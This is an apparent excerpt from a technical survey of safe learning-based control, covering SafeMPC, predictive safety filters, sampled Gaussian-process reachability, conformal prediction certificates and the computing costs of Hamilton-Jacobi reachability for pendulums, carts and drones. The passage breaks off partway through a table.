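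Every input the controller applies is therefore the first input of a safe plan, so the system never violates a constraint as long as the confidence bound holds. The probability δ enters the argument only through this assumption, so the risk does not add up over time.

Berkenkamp's second result is that following the stored plan puts the system inside the terminal set T steps later. This requires a backup controller that never lets the system leave the terminal set once it is inside, as Koller and colleagues assumed in 2018. The 2019 version and the thesis allow the system to leave the terminal set as long as it stays within the constraint set, so the second result can fail after a fallback. The safety proof still works, provided the backup controller respects the input limits, a condition that the 2018 paper states and the two later assumptions omit.

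### Why a new plan need not exist

Many predictive controllers rely on a proof of *recursive feasibility*, which means that if the planning problem has a solution now, it will also have one at the next step. Koller and colleagues explain why they cannot prove this for SafeMPC. After one step, the new plan needs another final step that takes the whole predicted ellipsoid into the terminal set again. Such a step may not exist, particularly if the terminal set is not invariant. The problem is also non-convex, so a solver can miss a solution that exists.

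The fallback rule makes such a proof unnecessary. Safety requires only that a valid plan is stored, and the first one is stored from the start. It doesn't matter whether the search fails because no plan exists or because the solver stops before finding one. The rule does not protect against a solver that reports a plan as valid when it violates a condition.

A model update can also make the planning problem unsolvable. As Berkenkamp points out, the theory guarantees that the true dynamics lie within the confidence intervals, but not that these intervals shrink with every measurement. On the wet road, for example, the two-sigma band guaranteed 6.0 m/s² of braking at 15 m before the first measurement, but only 5.9 m/s² after it. A plan that needs 6.0 m/s² there passes the check with the old model but fails it with the new one.

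The old plan is nevertheless still safe. If the bound holds after every update, the true shortfall lies in both the old band and the new one, so it is still at most 2.0 m/s², the old band's upper limit. An old plan therefore remains valid under the model that produced it, and the controller doesn't have to check it again.

This argument assumes that the disturbance stays the same. If someone switches on a fan, as Fisac and colleagues did during their drone's flight, the old plan and the new one can both be wrong. SafeMPC has no online check like that of Akametalu and colleagues, although its predictions would make one easy to add, since a measured state outside R₁ shows that the bound has failed.

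### A safe region to return to

The proof assumes that a backup controller and a terminal set are already available. For a car, driving slowly along the middle of the lane may be enough, but Koller and colleagues admit that for general systems, a terminal set and controller that meet their assumption are "difficult to find". They suggest that methods for computing stability regions from a learned model might provide them.

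The terminal set also has to be large enough. In the one-dimensional example, halving it to the interval from −0.1 to 0.1 would rule out every plan of two or more steps without feedback, and every plan of four or more steps with feedback. For horizons of up to five steps, the farthest the system could be from zero would fall from 0.93 to 0.35 without feedback, and from 1.41 to 0.84 with feedback.

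In the pendulum experiment, Koller and colleagues took the terminal set from a conservative inner approximation of the pendulum's true region of attraction, the set of states from which the backup controller brings it back upright. An engineer with a real pendulum and an incomplete model would not know this region. The 2018 paper describes the backup controller as derived from the approximate model, while the 2019 version and the thesis describe it as derived from a linearised version of the true system. The experiments therefore test only whether SafeMPC can use a safe region that is already given.

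### Constants that nobody measures

The first prediction method needs the disturbance's Lipschitz constant L. Koller and colleagues note that a finite L exists whenever the RKHS norm is bounded and the kernel is continuously differentiable, but calculating a number for L requires the norm bound B. For the squared exponential kernel with σ_f = 1, L is at most B/ℓ. On the wet road, where ℓ is 5 m, this upper limit is 0.2 m/s² per metre for B = 1 and 2 m/s² per metre for B = 10.

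An error in B therefore affects the prediction through both the confidence factor β and L. The effect through L grows with each step. In the one-dimensional example without feedback, raising L from 0.1 to 1 widens the five-step prediction from 0.31 to 1.55, with the confidence term held at 0.05.

The experiments fix β at 2, so the uniform bound that the proof needs is no longer guaranteed. The theory also assumes a bounded constraint set, but the pendulum had no state constraints. Only the requirement that every plan end in the terminal set kept it from falling.

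SafeMPC assumes that the exact state is available for planning, although the GP learns from noisy observations. If the state is known only to lie in some region, the controller can start the prediction from that region instead of a point. In the one-dimensional example, an initial uncertainty of ±0.02 adds 0.03 to the half-width after five steps without feedback.

SafeMPC also requires the dynamics to be deterministic. Berkenkamp shows how to account for random disturbances by adding an ellipsoid to each prediction, but the backup controller is harder to adapt. Normally distributed disturbances are unbounded, so one will eventually push the system out of any bounded region. Koller and colleagues say they consider only deterministic systems because a suitable controller and region are difficult to design.

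### Exploring a pendulum

Koller and colleagues tested SafeMPC on a simulated pendulum that the controller had to balance upright. The state was the pendulum's angle and angular velocity. The known model was linear, assumed too small a mass and ignored friction. Before exploration began, the GP received 25 samples from the backup controller inside the terminal set.

The paper says that the motor is too weak to hold the pendulum beyond a certain angle. The input limit is given as ±1 without a unit, and is probably in scaled units. If it were in Nm, the motor could hold the pendulum at any angle, because gravity exerts a torque of at most 0.74 Nm for a mass of 0.15 kg and a length of 0.5 m.

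In the first experiment, the researchers could place the pendulum in any state before each measurement. The algorithm chose the state and input where the GP was least certain, considering only pairs that began a valid plan back to the terminal set. The researchers ran it with horizons from one to five steps and compared the *mutual information* of the samples, which measures how much they reduce the GP's uncertainty about the disturbance.

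With a horizon of one step, the samples had to stay within one step of the terminal set, and the information gained soon levelled off. A horizon of four steps gave the best result. With five steps, the algorithm was too cautious because the predicted uncertainty at the end of the plan was too large. In the one-dimensional example, too, plans of four steps fail at first and work once the model has improved. Berkenkamp therefore expects that the longest horizon would eventually give the best result if the experiment ran beyond its 300 iterations. He suggests starting with a short horizon and lengthening it as the model becomes more certain.

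How soon a longer horizon starts to help depends on how pessimistic the prediction is. *Towards safe and tractable Gaussian process-based MPC* (2024) gives two reasons why this type of prediction is overly conservative. It relies on global Lipschitz bounds, and it assumes the worst case independently at every step, although the true disturbance is one fixed function. The second assumption is like imagining that the wind on the crane's load reverses at every swing, which does far more harm than a steady wind. *A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models* (2025) also warns that methods that chain worst-case predictions can be "prohibitively conservative".

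Most real machines can't be reset to an arbitrary state, so the second experiment let the pendulum move continuously for 200 steps, starting in the terminal set. A horizon of four steps was again the best, with five slightly behind. In Koller and colleagues' 2019 results, runs with horizons of three and four steps had collected similar amounts of information after 50 steps, but the four-step runs were clearly ahead by step 200. These experiments measured how much the system learned, and the papers give no failure counts for the pendulum.

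### One plan for safety, another for performance

A plan for returning to safety is often a poor guide to what the machine should do. A racing driver can plan an emergency stop over a short distance, but has to look much further ahead to judge how the line into a bend will affect the speed after it. Over that longer horizon, worst-case ellipsoids would become too wide to be useful.

Koller and colleagues therefore plan two trajectories at once. The safety trajectory has T steps and must satisfy all the conditions above. The performance trajectory has H steps, is chosen for the best expected result, and can use any model. The two must share their first input (or the first few). The controller applies only that input before it plans again, so the safety proof holds however wrong the performance trajectory is.

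For the cart-pole experiment below, they approximated the performance trajectory with a sequence of normal distributions. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025), a review, explains that when a GP's input is uncertain, its prediction is generally not normally distributed, and approximating it by linearisation can overstate or understate the spread. An understated spread would be dangerous in a safety trajectory, but in a performance trajectory it can only lead to a worse choice among safe inputs.

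Koller and colleagues show by example that a simpler design, which finds the best input first and then replaces it with the nearest safe one, can fail. A system on the integers can move one step left, stay, or move one step right. It earns a reward of 2 at −1 and 1 at +1, but negative numbers are forbidden. From 0, the best input ignoring safety is a step left. The nearest safe input is to stay, so the system remains at 0 forever and earns nothing. A planner that optimises both trajectories together moves right and earns 1.

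This doesn't contradict the theorem of Oh, Nguyen and colleagues that a filter need not harm the final result. Their learner can adapt to the filter because it learns from the filter's effects, whereas the planner in this example plans without accounting for the filter.

On the pendulum, adding a five-step performance trajectory increased the information collected at every safety horizon except the one-step horizon. The cost rewarded uncertain states along the performance trajectory and penalised straying far from the safety trajectory.

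### A cart that must stop before the end of the rail

The 2019 version adds a task with a real constraint. A simulated cart balances a pole while it moves from position −2 to a goal at 2.6. The rail ends at 3.0, which leaves little room to overshoot, and the pole must not hit the floor. The learner had eight episodes of 50 steps and updated its model after every episode. The researchers ran this six times, for a total of 48 episodes per setting. The GP started without data, and β was again 2. The backup controller came from a linearised version of the true system.

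The comparison method, cautious MPC, plans only a performance trajectory. It enforces the constraints approximately, with a certain probability at each step, and has neither a terminal set nor a fallback plan. SafeMPC used a safety horizon of two steps.

| Performance horizon | Cautious MPC: failed episodes | Cautious MPC: final cost | SafeMPC: failed episodes | SafeMPC: final cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
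| 5 | 87.5% | 282 | 0% | over 1,000 |
| 10 | 10.4% | 164 | 0% | 661 |
| 15 | 18.7% | 153 | 0% | 163 |

The percentages correspond to 42, 5 and 9 failures in 48 episodes. According to Koller and colleagues, cautious MPC failed with the short horizon because it did not account for the later consequences of its actions. With the long horizon, the solver often seemed to find no valid plan, and cautious MPC had no earlier plan to fall back on. Since SafeMPC differs from cautious MPC in both its predictions and its fallback rule, the experiment cannot separate their effects. Testing cautious MPC with a fallback plan would have helped to do so.

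With a performance horizon of 15 steps, SafeMPC's final cost was only about 7% higher than that of cautious MPC, whose average leaves out the episodes in which it crashed. At shorter horizons, SafeMPC was safe but slow. The paper's formula defines the cost as 0.1 times the sum of squared distances to the goal. This gives a cart that never moves a cost of about 108, which is lower than every entry in the table, so the table seems to omit the factor of 0.1. Without that factor, the motionless cart has a cost of 1,079, so the entry "over 1,000" for a performance horizon of five steps suggests that SafeMPC hardly made progress towards the goal.

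Without a performance trajectory, the learner found no reasonable strategy. Lengthening the safety horizon did not reliably help. Results improved fairly steadily from episode to episode with a horizon of one or two steps, but fluctuated more with three or four. Koller and colleagues suspect that longer safety plans permit more aggressive manoeuvres, so the system has to switch to its return plan more often and then recover.

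None of the 48 episodes failed, which is encouraging, but 48 episodes are too few to establish a very low failure rate. If the episodes were independent and each had a 6% chance of failure, 48 episodes without a failure would still occur about 5% of the time.

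## Later predictive controllers: tighter predictions, safety filters and neural networks

SafeMPC's predictions widen quickly partly because the algorithm assumes the worst disturbance independently at every step. The disturbance is actually one fixed function, so the errors at different steps are related, and several later methods use this to plan further ahead.

### Errors that repeat

Take a cart on a line that should move by u at each step, but whose motor has a constant calibration offset θ. It really moves by (1 + θ)u, and the engineer knows only that θ lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The plan is to move out by 0.3 twice and then back by 0.3 twice. Whatever θ is, the cart ends exactly where it started, because the errors on the way back cancel those on the way out. A step-by-step enclosure misses this, since it allows the motor to be too strong on the way out and too weak on the way back:

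| Step | Planned move | Largest error if θ is constant | Largest error if θ can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.3 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 2 | +0.3 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 3 | −0.3 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 4 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.12 |

If all four moves went in the same direction, the two columns would agree, because the same θ would be the worst case for every move. The enclosure overestimates the error most when errors can cancel, as on a trip out to collect data and back to the terminal set. Errors also cancel when the controller overcorrects. For example, if feedback turns a deviation e into −0.8e + d at each step, where d is a constant offset of at most 0.05, then starting from zero the deviation after five steps is at most 0.04, while the enclosure gives a bound of 0.17.

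Treating the errors as independent random noise is wrong in the opposite direction, because it underestimates how much they add up. Independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 partly cancel, so their sum after 100 steps has a standard deviation of only 0.5. If the error is instead an unknown constant offset with the same standard deviation, the sum has a standard deviation of 5. *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control* (Lew, Sharma and colleagues, 2020) criticises a method for modelling uncertain parameters as Brownian motion, whose successive changes are independent, even though a parameter such as the mass of a robot's payload stays the same for the whole task.

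In their own method, a neural network trained on data from related systems supplies a set of basis functions, and the robot learns only how to weight them. Each choice of weights defines a whole disturbance function, so the same weights apply at every step of a plan. The robot keeps a confidence set of weights and accepts a plan only if it is safe for every choice in the set. If no safe plan reaches the goal yet, the robot explores until the set is small enough to allow one.

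The method needs training data from sufficiently similar systems and a robust control invariant set to start in, but no Lipschitz constant for the unknown dynamics. Lew and colleagues proved that all constraints hold jointly over the whole task with a chosen probability, and tested the method in simulation and on a free-floating spacecraft mock-up.

### Drawing whole functions from a Gaussian process

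A Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel has no finite list of weights to check. But a computer can draw random functions from it, each consistent with the data up to noise, and simulate a plan under each one. The difficulty is that the true function will almost certainly not be among them. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, solve this by requiring only that one of the sampled functions be close to the true one:

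1. Draw N functions from the GP after it has seen the data.
2. Simulate the planned inputs under each function.
3. Surround each simulated trajectory with balls large enough to cover the remaining error.

Suppose one sampled function differs from the true one by at most ε everywhere, and random noise adds at most w at each step. If the disturbance enters the state directly, the ball after k steps needs a radius of

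(ε + w)(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹)

where L limits how fast the next state can change with the present one. The true trajectory then stays inside the balls around that sample. Nobody knows which sample it is, so the plan has to satisfy the constraints for all of them.

For the cart, we can replace the random values of θ with five evenly spaced ones: −0.1, −0.05, 0, 0.05 and 0.1. One of them is always within 0.025 of the true value, so ε = 0.025 × 0.3 = 0.0075. All five simulated carts return to the start after four steps. L is 1 and there is no noise, so the balls have a radius of 0.03, a quarter of the enclosure's 0.12. The step-by-step method still handles the remaining error, which is now much smaller.

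### How many functions are enough

Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, one of the samples is within ε of the true function everywhere if

N ≥ ln(δ/2) / ln(1 − e^−(C + φ(ε)))

The term e^−φ(ε) is the probability that a function drawn from the GP prior stays within ε of zero everywhere. The number C accounts for the distance between the true function and the GP's mean, and can be calculated from the data and the bound B on the true function's RKHS norm.

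For δ = 0.01, the formula gives these sample counts:

| C + φ(ε) | Functions needed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 784 |
| 10 | about 117,000 |
| 15 | about 17 million |

This guarantee holds for one fixed function, as Fiedler and colleagues require, unlike the guarantee for the GP version of the data-driven Hamiltonian. The only randomness comes from the measurement noise and the samples the computer draws.

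But the theorem still requires B, and guessing high to be cautious now increases the required number of functions exponentially. Because C contains the term B²/2, raising B from 1 to 10 with the same data adds at least 49.5 to C and multiplies the required number of functions by at least 10²¹. This number also grows quickly as ε shrinks, especially for the rougher functions that Matérn kernels describe.

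### A controller that discards wrong models

A controller built on these predictions chooses a single sequence of inputs that satisfies the constraints and reaches the terminal set for every sampled function. After each step, it compares its old predictions with new ones that start from the measured state. It discards any function whose predictions have shifted more than they could if that function were close to the true one.

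Suppose the cart's true θ is 0.06 and the first input is 0.3. The cart moves to 0.318, while the five samples predicted 0.27, 0.285, 0.30, 0.315 and 0.33. A sample within ε of the true θ can be wrong by at most 0.0075, so only the one with θ = 0.05 remains.

Discarding sampled functions also makes it possible to prove recursive feasibility, which SafeMPC lacks. The old plan, shifted by one step and extended with a safe final input, is still feasible for every remaining function. The proof requires a terminal set that is invariant under all the sampled functions. The controller never draws new functions, so it learns during operation only by discarding existing ones.

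In their first experiment, Prajapat and colleagues predicted a simulated car's path through an evasive lane change lasting 51 steps, or about three seconds. The GP had 45 noise-free measurements. They drew 200, 20,000 and 20 million functions with δ = 0.01, and with enough samples the predicted region stayed inside the track. Koller and colleagues' ellipsoids had grown very large after 14 steps, and for longer horizons they became too large to compute. Prajapat and colleagues had optimised the inputs using the true dynamics, so this experiment tests the predictions and not the controller.

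The controller balanced a simulated pendulum while keeping its angular velocity within a limit. For δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.002, 70 functions drawn from the GP were enough, which means roughly one draw in ten was close enough, because the GP had little uncertainty left after 36 measurements.

Both experiments depend on numbers that the theorem takes as given. Prajapat and colleagues estimated the chance of a close draw by counting samples. This works when the chance is one in ten, but would take tens of millions of draws if it were one in ten million. They also calculated L from the sampled functions. For the car, L was 1.0016, so 51 steps magnify the remaining error about 53 times. If L were 1.1, the factor would be about 1,280.

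### Changing the learner's action as little as possible

SafeMPC chooses the system's actions itself. Wabersich and Zeilinger proposed in 2018 to use the same kind of return plan as a safety filter for any other controller. Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, explain the idea first for a system with known dynamics. At each step, the learner proposes an action u_L, and the filter solves

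minimise ‖u_L − u₀‖

over all plans u₀, …, u_{N−1} that satisfy the constraints and end in the terminal set. The filter then applies u₀. If some valid plan starts with the learner's own action, u₀ equals u_L and the filter changes nothing. The learner can be a neural network or even a human driver.

Suppose the cart has a perfect motor and can move by at most 0.3 per step between walls at −1.2 and 1.2. The terminal set runs from −0.2 to 0.2, and plans have three steps. At 0.7, the learner proposes a move of +0.3. That would take the cart to 1.0, and two steps back would only bring it to 0.4. The filter therefore reduces the move to +0.1, because from 0.8 the cart can get back to 0.2, the edge of the terminal set, in two steps.

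A filter based on the safety value function V would have allowed the full move. This cart can stop anywhere, so every position between the walls is safe, and V reflects this because it accounts for the whole future. The three-step filter never lets the cart go beyond 0.8, but with five-step plans it could also let the cart use all the space between the walls.

With disturbances, a longer horizon may not close the gap. The HJI calculation finds the best response for every state the disturbance can cause, while a predictive filter usually relies on a simple feedback rule chosen in advance. The filter may therefore reject states that V would certify. However, it needs no grid, and it changes the learner's action as little as it can, whereas the least restrictive law would replace it entirely.

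V is also computed in advance for every state, so a learner can receive a warning as it approaches the boundary. A predictive filter evaluates only the proposed action in the present state. Wabersich and colleagues suggest penalising the learner whenever the filter changes its action. They add that for a linear model with convex constraints, the filter's output changes continuously with the learner's action and its derivatives can be computed, so gradient-based learning algorithms can take the filter into account.

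### A filter for noise without limits

Normally distributed noise has no maximum, so no plan can be safe against every possible value. Wabersich and colleagues handle this with a linear model and two coupled trajectories. The filter plans a path z for an imaginary system without noise or model error, and a feedback rule K steers the real system towards it:

u = v + K(x − z)

where v is the planned input. The filter keeps the imaginary path away from the constraints by a margin that covers the likely deviation x − z. It calculates a worst-case set for the model error, which holds with probability p₁, and a second set for the noise, which holds with probability p₂ at each step. Their sum covers the total deviation with probability at least p₁p₂.

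Most predictive controllers restart the imaginary path from the measured state at every step. This filter continues the path from its own last prediction, so even a huge gust cannot make the next planning problem unsolvable. The filter uses the measured state only in the feedback rule and in the comparison with the learner's action.

The guarantee applies to each time step separately. A 98% level allows an average of up to 1.2 violations in a 60-step episode. The guarantee is much weaker than Koller and colleagues' δ-safety, which no controller can guarantee forever against unbounded noise.

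Wabersich and colleagues tested the filter at the 98% level on a simulated car that had to learn to follow a winding path without straying more than a metre from the middle of the road. They built the model from 30 seconds of driving. In the first 30 learning episodes, the unfiltered learner left the road many times, while the filtered one never did. Over 100 repetitions, the filter made learning slightly slower and the final result slightly worse on average.

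The method for bounding the model error assumes that the true system is linear, but the simulated car is nonlinear. The lack of safety violations in the simulation therefore shows that the filter can work, but doesn't confirm the 98% guarantee.

The same work partly remedies small terminal sets by letting the filter add every state on an earlier valid plan, since each has a known path to the terminal set. If the model is linear and the constraints are convex, the filter can also add every state between these states, because a weighted average of two valid plans is also valid. The initial terminal set can then be as small as a single resting point.

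### Trusting a neural network only where its copies agree

GPs require a lot of computation on large data sets, and many learning algorithms for complex machines use neural networks instead. A network alone gives no error bound. A common substitute, which Wang and colleagues also used, is to measure how much predictions differ across an *ensemble* of networks trained on the same data. In the ensembles considered here, each network predicts an average next state and the variance of the noise around it.

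*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* builds a filter called UPSi on such an ensemble. For a state with one component, it measures certainty as

noise variance / (noise variance + variance between the networks' averages)

The ratio is 1 when the networks agree perfectly. A plan may include only states and actions where the ratio exceeds a threshold. This stops the filter from finding a plan that looks safe only because the networks are wrong about unfamiliar states.

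Inside the permitted region, UPSi assumes that the ensemble's average is correct and that its noise estimate is not too small. The predicted ellipsoids then have to cover only the noise and the linearisation error, not repeated model error. Assuming that the average is correct is a strong assumption, since the networks can agree and still be wrong.

The ratio also measures disagreement relative to noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the networks' averages have a standard deviation of 0.05, certainty is 0.8. Certainty is still 0.8 if these standard deviations are 1 and 0.5, although the possible model error is ten times larger.

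In one test, the researchers trained five networks on 30,000 runs of a simulated cart-pole. The predicted ellipsoids consistently contained the 100,000 simulated trajectories used to check them. The researchers knew the noise limit and the required Lipschitz constants, which an engineer working with a real machine would have to supply.

The learning experiments used a simplified version of UPSi that replaced the ellipsoid calculation with one that needs no Lipschitz constants, dropped the feedback rule, and allowed plans to break constraints with a penalty. The researchers acknowledge that these changes remove the formal guarantee. This version filtered a reinforcement learner's actions on a pendulum, a cart-pole and a drone with 12 state variables, with eight random seeds each. It caused fewer constraint violations than an earlier ensemble-based filter without a certainty rule, especially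 on the cart-pole and the drone, and the learner's final scores were about as good as without a filter. These results support the certainty rule as a practical safeguard.

### Error bounds from past mistakes

*Conformal prediction* uses any model's past errors to bound its next error, without needing a kernel or a norm. Suppose a network predicts a car's stopping distance, and its errors in nine new tests are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.5 metres. If the tenth test is like the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, so it has an 80% chance of being no larger than the eighth error, 0.9 metres. If the network predicts 6 metres, the 80% interval is therefore 5.1 to 6.9 metres.

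With n calibration tests and a permitted error rate α, the bound is the error with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest. For the car's nine tests, the 90% bound is the largest error, 1.5 metres. Nine tests are too few for a 95% bound, and a 99% bound requires at least 99.

The guarantee requires *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the order of the calibration cases and the new case does not change their joint probability. Independent draws from the same distribution are exchangeable. Even then, the guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets and new cases. For example, if one road in ten is icy, a 90% bound could hold on every dry road and fail on every icy one.

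Successive states on one trajectory are not exchangeable, because each depends on the one before. One remedy is to treat each trajectory as a single case and score it by its largest weighted error over all steps. This also accounts for errors that repeat from step to step. Another is to calibrate each step separately and divide the total error rate α among the steps. For a total error rate of 10% over 50 steps, each step may fail only 0.2% of the time, which requires at least 499 calibration trajectories.

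### Certifying a policy after training it

*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal prediction to learned control *policies*, rules that choose an action for each state. Its algorithm, ReCORS, trains a policy, a neural model of the dynamics and a third network that estimates the model's error. It rewards the policy for its score on the task and for keeping the predicted states, with their error intervals, away from unsafe states. Training begins with a short horizon and lengthens it step by step.

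A change of policy breaks exchangeability. If a car has only driven slowly so far, the errors from those trips are a poor guide to the errors under a policy that takes bends at speed. Ma and colleagues therefore collect new trajectories with the latest policy in every round of training. The certificate must also come from trajectories of the policy that the machine will use, so the machine has to run that policy many times before anyone knows whether it is safe. Outside a simulator, those runs carry the risk that safe learning is meant to avoid.

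For the final check, they used 1,000 trajectories to calibrate the intervals for α = 0.1, and then computed predictions from 2,000 new starting states. If a share s of these starts passes the check, their theorem gives a probability of safety of at least

(s − √(ln(2/δ) / 4000)) · (1 − α)(1 − δ)

With δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.03. Even if all 2,000 starts pass, the certificate cannot exceed 83%.

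The theorem assumes that the intervals hold with probability 90% for every fixed starting state, but conformal prediction guarantees this only on average over starting states. The 10% of failures could all occur on starts that passed the check. Subtracting α from the first bracket, instead of multiplying it by 1 − α, allows for this. The correction hardly changes the certificate if all starts pass, but lowers it from 40% to 35% if half do.

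Ma and colleagues compared ReCORS with five other safe-learning methods in seven simulated settings, including one with 72 state variables. On the cart-pole, none of the other methods had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps, while ReCORS was safe with high probability for at least 50. In some drone tests, other methods had guarantees that lasted about as long, but only because their drones had learned to stay almost still, which earned very little reward. Some methods scored better than ReCORS on certain tasks but were very unsafe.

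All these certificates end with the horizon, and ReCORS has no terminal set to cover what happens afterwards.

### Planning from camera images

All these methods assume that the controller can measure the state, but a robot with only a camera has to infer it. One approach is a *latent world model*, a set of neural networks that compresses images into a short list of numbers and predicts how these numbers change after each action. A controller can then plan with the predicted numbers, much as SafeMPC plans with predicted states.

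Conformal prediction can bound the error in those numbers, but the constraint is usually on a physical quantity, such as the distance to a wall, so the engineer also needs a bound on the error in converting the numbers back into metres. The numbers must also capture everything that matters for safety. At 5 metres from the wall, the car that brakes at 8 m/s² can stop in time if it is travelling at 1 m/s but not at 10 m/s, and a single sharp photograph looks the same at both speeds.

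## What the computations cost and how the cost is reduced

The two methods do their heavy computing at different times. Reachability analysis solves the HJI equation before the machine moves, and at each control step the controller only looks up V and the safe action in a table. SafeMPC needs a terminal set and a backup controller in advance, and then solves an optimisation problem at every step. The drone flown by Akametalu and colleagues ran at 30 Hz, which leaves 33 milliseconds for each step.

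### The price of a grid

An HJI solver stores V at every point of a grid. With 101 points per dimension and 8 bytes per value, one copy of V takes up this much memory:

| State variables | Grid points | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,201 | 82 kB |
| 3 | 1.03 million | 8.2 MB |
| 4 | 104 million | 0.83 GB |
| 5 | 10.5 billion | 84 GB |
| 6 | 1.06 trillion | 8.5 TB |

Computing time grows at least as fast, because each round of the calculation processes every grid point. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) puts the practical limit of grid methods so far at six state variables.

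A coarser grid takes less memory but locates the boundary less accurately. With 31 points per dimension, six variables need only 7.1 GB, but the spacing over the drone's altitude range of 2.3 metres grows from 2.3 to 7.7 cm. In the pursuit game of Mitchell and colleagues, the largest error in the boundary was about one cell, so the engineer would have to add a margin more than three times as wide as on the finer grid.

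Using the finished table takes little computation. To find V between grid points, the controller interpolates between the values at the corners of one cell, and a four-dimensional cell has 16 corners.

### Why the safe set changes in batches

Akametalu and colleagues do not recompute the safe set at every step, because both parts of the calculation are too slow. A new measurement changes the disturbance bound in nearby states, which can change V even in distant states from which the machine might have to pass through that region.

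An exact GP prediction requires solving a system of equations with one row per measurement, and the work grows with the cube of the number of measurements. At 30 Hz, a 60-second flight produces 1,800 measurements and a matrix of 26 MB. An hour of flying produces 108,000 measurements and a matrix of 93 GB, and the prediction takes 216,000 times as much work. Akametalu and colleagues reduce the computation by training the GP on a subset of the measured states.

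The solver also needs the disturbance bound at every grid point. Computing the GP's standard deviation at one point takes about n² operations for n measurements. With 1,000 measurements and a three-variable grid of a million points, this adds up to about 10¹² operations, roughly 3,000 times as many as fitting the GP. Akametalu and colleagues did not update after every data point or use faster "sparse" GPs, leaving both to future work.

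### What a sparse GP does to the guarantee

A sparse GP summarises n measurements with a much smaller number m of representative points, which typically reduces the computation from n³ to about nm². Whether the error bound still holds depends on the approximation method.

The simplest way to reduce computation is to discard measurements. Koller and colleagues keep at most 150, chosen where the GP is least certain. Using fewer data widens the confidence band, which mainly reduces performance. The uniform bound still holds if the choice of points is independent of their measurement noise. In closed loop this condition isn't quite met, because a noisy measurement influences where the machine goes next, and therefore which points are kept.

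Other approximations use all the data but restrict the functions that the GP can represent. One allows only weighted sums of kernel bumps at the m chosen points. Suppose the car on the wet road uses bumps at 10 and 20 m, where it took its two measurements. At 30 m the exact GP has a standard deviation of 0.99 m/s². The approximation gives 0.014 m/s², because both bumps are close to zero there, and so is any sum of them with moderate weights. A controller that relied on this band would treat unmeasured road as almost perfectly known. Better approximations restore the missing variance, but the safety proof then needs an error bound derived for the approximation.

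### One optimisation problem per step

SafeMPC's solver chooses T inputs, one for each step of the plan. To evaluate a candidate plan, it computes the chain of ellipsoids, each of which needs a GP prediction and the previous ellipsoid's radius, and checks the constraints. It then adjusts the inputs and repeats the process. Because the problem is non-convex, a solver such as Ipopt, which Koller and colleagues suggest, may return a plan that is only locally optimal or fail to find one.

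Computing the radius requires an eigenvalue calculation inside the optimisation. Koller and colleagues use power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a trial vector by a matrix until the vector lines up with the ellipsoid's longest axis. They stop after p² rounds for p state variables and report that this seems accurate enough. Stopping early can make the radius too small but never too large. For a pendulum with two state variables, which gets four rounds, the radius comes out 1.5% too small if the squared half-axes are 1 and 0.9 and the first trial vector weights both axes equally. The error is small, but underestimating the radius is unsafe, and the proof doesn't allow for it.

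The problem grows moderately with the horizon and the number of state variables. The numbers of inputs and GP predictions are proportional to the horizon. Describing an ellipsoid takes 5 numbers with two state variables and 90 with twelve, and the eigenvalue computation grows roughly as p⁴. A grid over twelve variables, by contrast, would have about 10²⁴ points.

However, the number of measurements needed still grows quickly with the number of variables. The pendulum's disturbance depends on two state variables and an input, so 150 measurements are enough for a grid with about five values of each. The cart-pole has four state variables and an input, so even three values of each would take 243 measurements.

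Because the controller can always fall back on the stored plan, an engineer can give the solver a fixed deadline without weakening the safety proof. Missed deadlines reduce performance, and if the solver missed every one, the backup controller would eventually take over and stay in control. The proof assumes, however, that a successful search takes no time. If the search takes a whole control step, the plan has to start from the region predicted for the next step, which adds one step of uncertainty.

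### Measured solve times

Koller and colleagues report no solve times, even in their 2019 version. They say that computing the GP's uncertainty along the plan takes most of the computation time, and that carefully optimised code should run in real time.

Prajapat and colleagues timed their controller, which plans with functions sampled from a GP. For a pendulum with two state variables and 70 sampled functions, one iteration of the solver took 104.6 ms on average, with a spread of 11.9 ms. They ran it on a server processor (an AMD EPYC 7543P) and an RTX 4090 graphics card. The pendulum's time step was 15 ms, so the controller was about seven times too slow for a real pendulum of this kind, though it could still be used in simulation.

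They also ran only one iteration per time step, a common shortcut that improves the previous plan instead of solving the problem completely. Their safety theorem assumes a plan that satisfies every constraint, and a single iteration doesn't ensure that.

### Splitting the system and reusing old answers

The drone model in *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* has ten state variables: three for position, three for velocity, and four for pitch, roll and their rates. A grid with 50 points per dimension would have about 10¹⁷ points. At the paper's estimate of a millisecond per point, the calculation would take three million years.

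Near hover, though, pitch moves the drone only in the x direction, roll only in y, and thrust only in z. The system therefore splits into two subsystems with four state variables each and one with two. The solver computes a safe set for each subsystem, and the drone is safe if it is safe in all three. The largest grid now has about six million points.

The same work adds two further savings. A *warm start* begins the calculation from the previous V instead of from the margin l. The solver can also run to convergence on a coarse grid first and use the result as the starting point on the fine one. On a 2015 MacBook Pro, the computation times were:

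| Technique | First safe set | Update for a new disturbance bound |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting only | 3.2 hours | 3.1 hours |
| With warm start | 3.2 hours | 22 minutes |
| With warm start and coarse grid | 4.8 minutes | 2 minutes |

The paper lists 2.7 hours for computing the first safe set, but its times for the three subsystems add up to 3.2 hours. In a full simulation with the other software running, an update took 3.3 minutes on average, during which the drone stayed inside a contracted safe set.

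The car shows why a warm start saves time. Suppose that its disturbance bound rises from 0.2 to 0.25 m/s². At 5 m from the wall and 4 m/s, V should fall from 0.56 to 0.43:

| Length of the game | V, starting from the margin | V, starting from the old V |
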